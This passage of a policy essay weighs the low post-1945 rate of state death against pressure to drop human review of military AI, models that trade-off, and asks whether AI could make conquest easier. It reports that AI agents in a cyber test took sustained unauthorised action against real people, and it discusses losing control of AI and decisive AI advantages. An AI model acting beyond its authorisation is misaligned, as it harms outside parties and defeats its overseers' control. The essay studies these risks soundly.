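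This is plausible for air defence or cyberattacks, but human review can sometimes be useful even when time is short. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* itself describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had only minutes in 1983 to assess a computer's warning of American missiles and correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more concerned that people could lose control through dependence on AI, without anyone seizing power. They describe armed forces that hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, until removing the AI would leave the country exposed to attack.

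Kulveit and colleagues also describe a domestic motive for delegating to AI. Soldiers can refuse orders and officials can build their own power bases, whereas AI systems would do neither if the ruler could control them. For a president who fears a coup more than an invasion, this may be the best reason to delegate, and it does not depend on how often states are eliminated.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes the problem worse. Jedlička expects people in real societies to organise against a technology that threatens them, and governments to respond. This is a fair criticism of any prediction that delegation is inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and expect companies that profit from AI to spend money to defeat it. Armed forces also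 work largely in secret, so the public may not learn that review has weakened until something goes wrong.

Jedlička also stresses that beliefs about AI can be self-fulfilling, as when a false rumour that a bank is failing causes the withdrawals that ruin it. If two governments each believe the other is about to drop human review, both may drop it, although neither had planned to.

### A model of the decision

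A few more terms make the earlier comparison between defeat and AI error more exact. Dropping human review makes sense if

*D × s × L > q × C*.

Here *D* is the extra chance that the state dies within some period because its military lags, *s* is the share of that extra chance that dropping review would remove, and *L* is the loss if the state dies. On the other side, *q* is the extra chance, over the same period, that AI without review causes a disaster, either through an error or because people lose control of it, and *C* is the loss from that disaster.

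Nobody has measured how much falling behind rivals raises the risk of state death, so the table uses an assumed fivefold increase in annual risk. For a state that keeps up, it uses two annual rates, 0.5 per cent, which is close to the rate of violent state death before 1945, and 0.05 per cent, which is a little above the rate since. The last two rows assume that the AI disaster would be exactly as bad as the death of the state.

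| | 0.5% a year | 0.05% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death over 20 years without lag | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Risk of death over 20 years with lag | 39.7% | 4.9% |
| Added by lag (*D*) | 30 points | 4 points |
| Highest acceptable *q* if dropping review removes all the added danger | 30% | 4% |
| Highest acceptable *q* if it removes a fifth of the added danger | 6% | 0.8% |

The fall in state death considerably weakens the argument for delegating to AI. At the older rate, a government could rationally accept nearly eight times as much risk from its own AI as at the newer one.

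But it doesn't make the acceptable risk small. *Superintelligence Strategy* recounts that when physicists worried the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. A 4 per cent chance is more than 10,000 times as high.

Compton was thinking of the destruction of everyone on Earth, which would make *C* much larger than *L*. If the government of a country of 10 million people gave foreign lives the same weight as its own citizens', the death of all humanity would be at least 800 times as bad as the death of the state. Every figure in the last two rows would then fall below 0.04 per cent. Few governments give foreigners that much weight, so they would probably accept a far higher risk than humanity as a whole should want them to take.

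*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives an example in which military leaders accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction because holding back on AI would mean a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. But the 99 per cent applies only if there is a war. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has a 10 per cent chance of fighting a major war in the next 20 years, that it would lose half the time even with the dangerous AI, and that one defeat in five ends the state. Holding back then adds 0.10 × 0.49 × 0.2, or about 1 percentage point, to the risk that the state is eliminated. The figure would be higher if falling behind also made an attack more likely. With these numbers, it would be absurd to accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction to avoid a 1-point increase in that risk.

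Once an enemy has invaded, the chance of war is 100 per cent, and the same calculation gives nearly 10 percentage points. Pressure to delegate is therefore likely to rise abruptly when a war begins, when officials also have the least time to test anything.

### Adopting AI while keeping review

The term *s* matters because a state can adopt AI without giving up human review. Software that sorts satellite images or predicts engine failures may remove most of a state's lag while officers still choose the targets. Dropping review would then bring only a small further gain, or none if the officers catch enough of the system's mistakes.

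The share is probably largest where decisions must be made within seconds. Since about 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. Automation of this kind has also killed people by mistake. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it is more important for a person to explicitly approve any attack that is severe or might escalate a conflict than to approve every low-level engagement. It is hard to know in advance which attacks those are. Destroying a radar station with a drone may seem routine, but if the radar was part of the enemy's warning system against nuclear missiles, its loss could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

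### Why the pressure could still be strong

Leaders respond more to particular enemies than to the average rate at which states are eliminated. A Polish or Taiwanese minister has little reason to care that most states are safe. Leaders who lose their state can also almost never get it back, so a cautious government might take precautions that the average risk doesn't seem to justify.

Rulers also have their own positions to protect. Between 1946 and 2008, a government had very roughly a 0.4 per cent chance each year of losing power through foreign-imposed regime change. Under the same assumption that lag multiplies the annual risk by five, it would add about 26 percentage points to a ruler's risk over 20 years, nearly as much as it adds to a state's risk of death at the older rate. This is probably an overestimate, because foreign powers removed many of those governments by helping local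 officers stage a coup, which better weapons would not have prevented. Small losses of land are more common still, but hardly any government would knowingly risk an AI disaster to prevent one.

The fear may also be unfounded. Governments can count missiles from satellites, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is hard to count and that even experts measure its abilities poorly. A government that overestimates its rival may not find out for years.

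Some people gain from such overestimates. In the same article, Rendall and two co-authors say much of the lobbying for a race with China comes from the American technology industry. They compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The industry now has a direct stake in military demand. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites as evidence of the government's interest in military AI.

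Career incentives inside the armed forces can have a similar effect. An officer who delays a new system for extra tests may be blamed at once, while one who skips them may have moved to another post before anything fails. This would weaken review even in a country under no threat.

### Why most states can wait

A state that lags for a short time runs little extra risk. At a base rate of 0.05 per cent a year and with the same multiplier, two years of lag add 0.4 percentage points to its chance of dying. In those two years it can watch how a rival's system performs, learn from its accidents and copy what works. At the older rate, the same delay would add about 4 points, which is much harder to justify.

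Copying a rival's AI may be fairly easy. Some developers publish their models openly, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead. The first country to adopt a technology also doesn't always make the best use of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany overtook it by the Second, and uses this example to show that states must integrate new weapons quickly. The example also shows that a state can start late and still overtake the leader, since the Treaty of Versailles had barred Germany from owning tanks.

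Waiting to delegate to AI would be much more dangerous if the first state to build vastly better AI could disarm the others before they caught up. That would change the conditions that have made the elimination of states rare since 1945, and the record from that period can't rule out such a change.

Governments have shown restraint under greater threat than most face now. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than winning a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The example is imperfect, because the United States also built missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet ones in their silos. But both superpowers kept people in charge of launching. Even the Soviet "dead hand" system reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

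### What the great powers said and did in 2025 and 2026

The clearest official version of the race argument is American. On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He described military AI as a race in which speed wins, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (An AI system is aligned if it does what the people responsible for it intend.)

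Hegseth ordered seven projects, with monthly reports on their progress. One is to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another gives leading AI models to the department's three million personnel. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. He also set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were already at war.

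Officials seem to have understood the message. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for the managers who buy the department's technology, calls the memo an unambiguous mandate to adopt AI at wartime speed.

Keeping ahead of rivals was thus an explicit reason for the policy. But Hegseth claimed that the United States was already in the lead, and his stated aim was dominance. He did not suggest that the country might be conquered or lose territory. Rendall's earlier argument that great powers compete for rank, even when this makes them somewhat less safe, explains this better than fear of state death does. So a low rate of state death gives little reason to expect the United States to slow down.

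The memo does not mention human review of decisions to use force. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such decisions, and Hegseth did not cancel it. But he ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his memo. Since the directive is not a law, the new board might also be able to waive parts of it.

Hegseth also wanted every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", so that suppliers could not impose limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. So firms don't always push for less review, though a government can turn to a more willing supplier.

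Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the emphasis on speed. That same month, a senior American defence official told *The Washington Post* that the department still required a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, according to the reference page *Nuclear command and control*. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* collects similar statements from China and Russia. Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China assigned ultimate responsibility to humans in a November 2025 white paper. Russia told a nuclear treaty conference in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role.

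Presidents give up little by making these promises, because they gain almost nothing by letting software start a nuclear war. The promises are also vague. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds little clarity about what governments mean by terms like "human control". A person might make the final decision based on an AI-generated warning that nobody has time to check. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* therefore calls a human in the loop necessary but far from sufficient.

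It is less clear that China sees itself in the same race. Rendall and his co-authors find that China has not obviously talked or acted in public as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States. The United States has not consistently acted as though it were in such a race either. It has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if American survival depended on staying ahead.

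Jedlička notes that the Chinese state is nonetheless putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. A country can automate its drones and logistics without trying to build a machine more intelligent than people. But if Chinese leaders come to believe American talk of a race, they may start racing to build such a machine.

### States in immediate danger

Ukraine is the best test of whether the threat of elimination makes a government give up human review. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones on an enormous scale. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how each side felt it had to match the other's drones, and how little effect years of diplomacy about weapons had once the fighting started.

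Ukraine's stated policy still keeps people in control of final decisions. *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that by the end of 2025 neither side had fielded weapons that identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action. This is fairly strong evidence that states can adopt AI without removing human review, even under extreme pressure. But the policy may be easier to keep because the technology was not ready, and it will be tested more fully when an autonomous drone is clearly better than a supervised one.

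Russia and Ukraine have already moved some way toward delegating to AI. Each side's jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both have built drones that can follow a target by themselves after a person has chosen it. A state can use these drones and still keep its rule that a person must make the decision to attack, because the pilot selects the target. But once the link is cut, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian car drives past.

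An earlier exception may have occurred in Libya. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that a drone operating without human oversight probably attacked retreating fighters there in March 2020. The UN experts who first described the episode did not establish whether an operator was involved.

Long wars may also weaken review by exhausting the people who do it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that a fragile state with too few trained officials might let AI take over intelligence, coordination and some decisions. Its authors call this the most speculative part of their argument. This would happen only if such states obtained very capable AI and their commanders preferred speed to predictability. Soldiers have good reason to want predictable weapons, since an unreliable one may hit their own side. AI could even improve oversight if it took over routine work and gave tired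 staff more time for important decisions.

The older state death rate in the model may be too low for a state like Ukraine. But a government under attack can also lose its country because its own AI makes a bad decision, such as killing an ally's soldiers or giving a nuclear-armed enemy a reason to escalate. Ukraine's foreign suppliers might also withhold weapons if Ukrainian drones began attacking civilians without anyone's approval.

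### Clients with a protector

A state with a reliable protector has much less to gain from delegating to AI, because its survival depends little on the quality of its own forces. Luxembourg, for example, relies on its NATO allies for defense, so waiting ten seconds for an officer to approve a shot would not lead to its conquest.

The calculation changes if the client doubts its protector's promise. Suppose that the client's military lag makes no difference while the protector stays, but that without the protector it would face the older death rate of 0.5 per cent a year, or five times that if it lagged. If the chance of abandonment were one in five (again an invented figure), lagging would add about 6 percentage points to the client's risk of death over 20 years, more than it would for an unprotected state at the newer rate. A great power could therefore increase the pressure on its allies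 to delegate, even without building new weapons, by threatening them or hinting that it may leave them.

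## Could AI make conquest easier again?

The low rate of state death since 1945 comes from a period when people fought the wars, policed the occupied towns and did the work that conquerors wanted to tax. AI may change all of this, in which case the post-war rate could badly understate the danger of falling behind. Similarly, the low rate of state death on the Correlates of War list up to 1859 did not predict the 14 deaths in the next 12 years.

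The political scientist Erik Gartzke raised an early version of this worry in *Democracy and Robots* (2020), a set of lecture slides. Gartzke argued that a state can make what it wants, buy it or take it, and prefers to take it when that is cheap. Robots could make it cheap to occupy countries with less sophisticated armies, which might bring a "second colonial era". Gartzke expected occupiers to seek obedience more often than resources. The slides contain no data, so their claims are best treated as hypotheses to test.

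### Could machines police an occupied country?

Surveillance and robots could reduce the number of soldiers an occupier needs. In the earlier example, holding France cost about 6 per cent of French output, while Germany extracted 37 per cent. Replacing nine in ten soldiers with machines at no cost would have saved Germany only about 5 per cent of French output. In Afghanistan in 2011, the same reduction would have cut the American bill from about five times Afghan output to about half of it, still more than the 37 per cent Germany extracted from France. Automation would therefore change whether occupation is profitable mainly in countries between these extremes, and the savings would be smaller than these estimates because the machines also cost money.

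The best evidence probably comes from Xinjiang, in western China. From 2016 the police there fed checkpoint records, phone searches and camera footage into a single system that flagged people as suspicious. According to a leaked Chinese document, the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Officers could hardly have compiled such a list by hand in a week.

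But police still had to detain, question and guard the people the software picked out. The researcher Adrian Zenz counted about 100,000 advertised security jobs in Xinjiang in the year to mid-2017, roughly four for every 1,000 residents, and the region's security spending nearly doubled in 2017. Journalists who returned in 2021 saw fewer checkpoints and police. Perhaps surveillance can maintain control with fewer police after a much larger force has imposed it, though fear of the camps may explain the lack of unrest just as well.

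*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments elsewhere in China bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that protests then became less common. These governments already had working police forces and informants who spoke the local language, both of which a foreign occupier usually lacks.

Israel's experience at the Gaza border shows the danger of relying too much on such technology. In 2021 it completed a barrier there with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns, at a cost of about $1.1 billion, and it kept relatively few soldiers nearby. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used cheap drones to disable many of the cameras and guns, and its fighters broke through in dozens of places. Later systems may do better. SOAS's *AI warfare and power* points out that states refine surveillance and automated targeting under live conditions.

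In occupied Ukraine, Russia has routed internet traffic through Russian networks, where its security services can monitor it. Russia holds the area with about half as many police and troops as it would need under Quinlivan's ratio. But many of its opponents have fled, and a large Russian army is nearby, so it is hard to attribute much of Russia's control to this monitoring.

AI could also help the resistance. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* argues that cheap AI drones will weaken states' grip on territory by letting small groups attack distant infrastructure. It adds that great powers may respond with more surveillance. The occupier presumably has the advantage where it controls the phone network and everything that crosses the border. A resistance movement that gets drones from a friendly neighbour would be much harder to suppress.

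### What would an automated economy be worth to a conqueror?

When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, German miners and railway workers refused to work for them, and at first the occupiers got very little coal. An occupier of automated mines would not face such a strike. Automation would also weaken Brooks's argument that a modern economy is hard to exploit because its engineers can emigrate or quietly stop trying. Gartzke's slides made the same exception for knowledge work, which governments have to reward because they can't coerce it. The exception would shrink if AI did most of that work.

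*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that control over automated infrastructure may come to matter more than taxes on a broad workforce, although individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt that infrastructure. This shift would be terrible for the inhabitants of a conquered country. During the Second World War, Germany had a reason to keep most West Europeans alive and working, but a conqueror that didn't need workers could expel them, which would also remove the resistance.

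The most valuable parts of such an economy might not survive the invasion. In 2022 Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable the machines it had sold to TSMC. The owners of a data centre could erase its AI models before the invaders arrived, much as Kuwait's banks moved their money. The invader might still capture the chips and the power supply, but chips become outdated within a few years. An invader that mainly wanted the models could steal a copy for far less than a war would cost.

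Land, minerals and energy can't be deleted or sent abroad over the internet as data can, so they could become a larger part of what a conqueror gains. Many of the places that have them are thinly populated and already easy to hold. But a country that can afford a robot army can usually afford to buy minerals. In *Blood and Robots*, a 2019 article, Gartzke writes that Rome might have conquered all of Eurasia with modern weapons, but that the industry needed to make them would have made trade more attractive than conquest. That reasoning fails if a rival threatens to cut off the supply.

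All of this is speculative, since mines, farms and factories still need many workers. Profit may also not be the most important motive for conquest. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tests predictions about unmanned war against fear, honour and interest, the motives that an Athenian delegation gives in Thucydides' history. Russia has kept fighting for Ukrainian land that loses money, so cheaper occupation would matter most to governments that want territory less than Putin does.

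### Would robots make governments readier to attack?

The RAND doctoral dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) models two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefit, though none of these effects is guaranteed.

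Palladium's *War by Other Means* argues that power is shifting from the people to the firms that make the machines, and that this erodes popular limits on the use of force. In a survey reported in the dissertation, robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russians' support for a hypothetical intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. This is a little evidence against a simple version of Palladium's argument. But the argument is partly that governments may no longer need the public's support, which a survey can't test.

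Gartzke doubts that fighting with robots will keep a country's losses low. An enemy that gains little by destroying machines will try to hurt people instead, probably civilians in the attacker's own country. Using drones also reveals little about how much suffering a government is willing to accept, so these wars may last a long time.

The same problem affects protectors. Schelling's garrison in West Berlin was convincing because its soldiers could die, and a garrison of robots would be much less convincing. But a protector that could send robots quickly and cheaply might be more likely to help. The dissertation therefore advises the United States to lower the cost of mobilising to make its commitments to other countries more credible.

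### The case that a short lead could be decisive

The strongest claims about AI and conquest concern a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist or catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI improved explosively. He thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes a milder statement from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority".

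For a lead to grow, AI must speed up its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces still more capable AI. The crucial uncertainty is whether this loop can accelerate without additional computing power. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes this moderately more likely.

If AI progress accelerates, a leader's advantage can grow even while the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the follower is six months behind. If AI ability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, then after 27 months the leader has completed ten doublings and the follower just over five, so the leader is about 26 times as capable.

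It is unclear whether 26 times would be enough to conquer anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions what a decisive advantage would look like and how intelligent the AI would have to be. It also considers whether mass persuasion could replace force. The paper opposes seeking such an advantage because AI systems capable of delivering it might have goals of their own.

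### Is AI progress speeding up?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it to solve problems and follow instructions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's previously secret loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping they would help developers agree on shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) then analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

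At the new pace, six months of progress reduces the loss as much as three and a half years did before, so a rival six months behind would have a far larger gap to close.

But the break may exaggerate the change. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If this explanation is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI used little test data and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is one.

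The loss also leaves out the second stage of training, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in a reply to OpenAI (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two broader indices of what models can do show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. We can learn nothing from one company's losses about the gap between two countries, or about how AI ability translates into military strength.

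### What AI can do to a network

Hacking is the military task with the best public evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security firm helped build the network over five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

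A jump from no successes to complete success within a few model generations is what one would expect if short leads mattered. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

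Breaking into a network is also far from enough to conquer a country. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian armed forces relied on. Ukraine switched to other systems and kept fighting. Thousands of copies of a model attacking many networks at once might do much more damage, but defenders can use the same models to find the weaknesses first.

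An attacker would also have to trust its own AI. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A similar failure in wartime could draw in another country.

### What stands between a lead and a conquest?

Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to conquering a great power. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligent AI would give a decisive advantage only if it undermined a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of a rival's five submarines at sea. It would still have a 23 per cent chance of missing at least one, which could carry dozens of warheads. A single breakthrough that revealed all the submarines at once would improve the attacker's odds, but the attacker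 could not safely test this in advance.

Most states have no nuclear weapons, and many lack a nuclear ally. A great power could defeat them without a decisive advantage, and often without AI. In 2003, for example, American forces reached Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq. AI would probably matter more for occupying these states than for defeating them.

A state with a lead in software would also have to turn it into a lead in weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and suggests that a state would need a very large lead in AI to make up for having fewer. In Ukraine, drones costing a few hundred dollars have made it dangerous for either army to gather tanks or troops near the front, which has mostly helped whichever side was defending. But Azerbaijan's drones helped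 it take land in 2020, when the Armenians had little defence against them. Cheap drones therefore seem to protect a state only if it has plenty of its own and can stop the enemy's.

Followers are also catching up faster. The AI Security Institute found that two openly published models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast models improve. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a leader four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about two to three times as long as its followers can.

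The real lead may be longer, because the institute counts from a model's release and a government could use the model before then. The institute also cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps. But theft could shorten the lead. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach only level two or three, while keeping out the best-resourced state spies requires level five.

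Armed forces may also be slow to use a lead. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) doubts that automation will transform war as quickly as enthusiasts expect, and notes that the gunpowder and aviation revolutions required major changes beyond the weapons. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI works best within stable institutions, and predicts that it will bring administrative complexity and chronic limited conflicts. A six-month lead gives little advantage if retraining an army takes three years. Hacking is the main exception, because a small team can use a new model on the day it arrives.

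Rivals could also try to stop the leader before it won. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. For this to work, they must know how far the leader has progressed. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the company published the figures only in November. A rival that relied on public information might act too late, or might bomb a data centre because of a false alarm and start a war.

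### Signs that conquest is becoming easier

Several changes would be visible from outside, some of them well before a state died.

| What AI might change | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Cost of occupation | An occupier withdraws most of its troops and police from a hostile area, the population stays, and control holds |
| Gains from conquest | An occupier runs captured mines or factories at a profit without local workers |
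| Balance of force | The side with newer AI quickly defeats an opponent with similar numbers and weapons |
| Nuclear retaliation | Nuclear states disperse their weapons or prepare to launch on warning because they fear AI can find their forces |
| Spread to followers | The gap between leading and openly available models grows from months to years |
| Choice of targets | Attackers seize and keep large, inhabited and defended areas, instead of the reefs and hilltops typical since 1945 |

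Counting state deaths would be a slow way to test whether AI had made conquest easier, because they are rare. If the rate since 1945 continued, the chance of two or more violent state deaths within five years would be about 4 per cent. Two in that time, in separate wars, would therefore be a strong sign that something had changed, but the cause might be American policy or a weaker norm against conquest. AI would be the more likely cause if the conquerors were ahead of their victims in AI and held the territory with far fewer soldiers than earlier occupiers needed.
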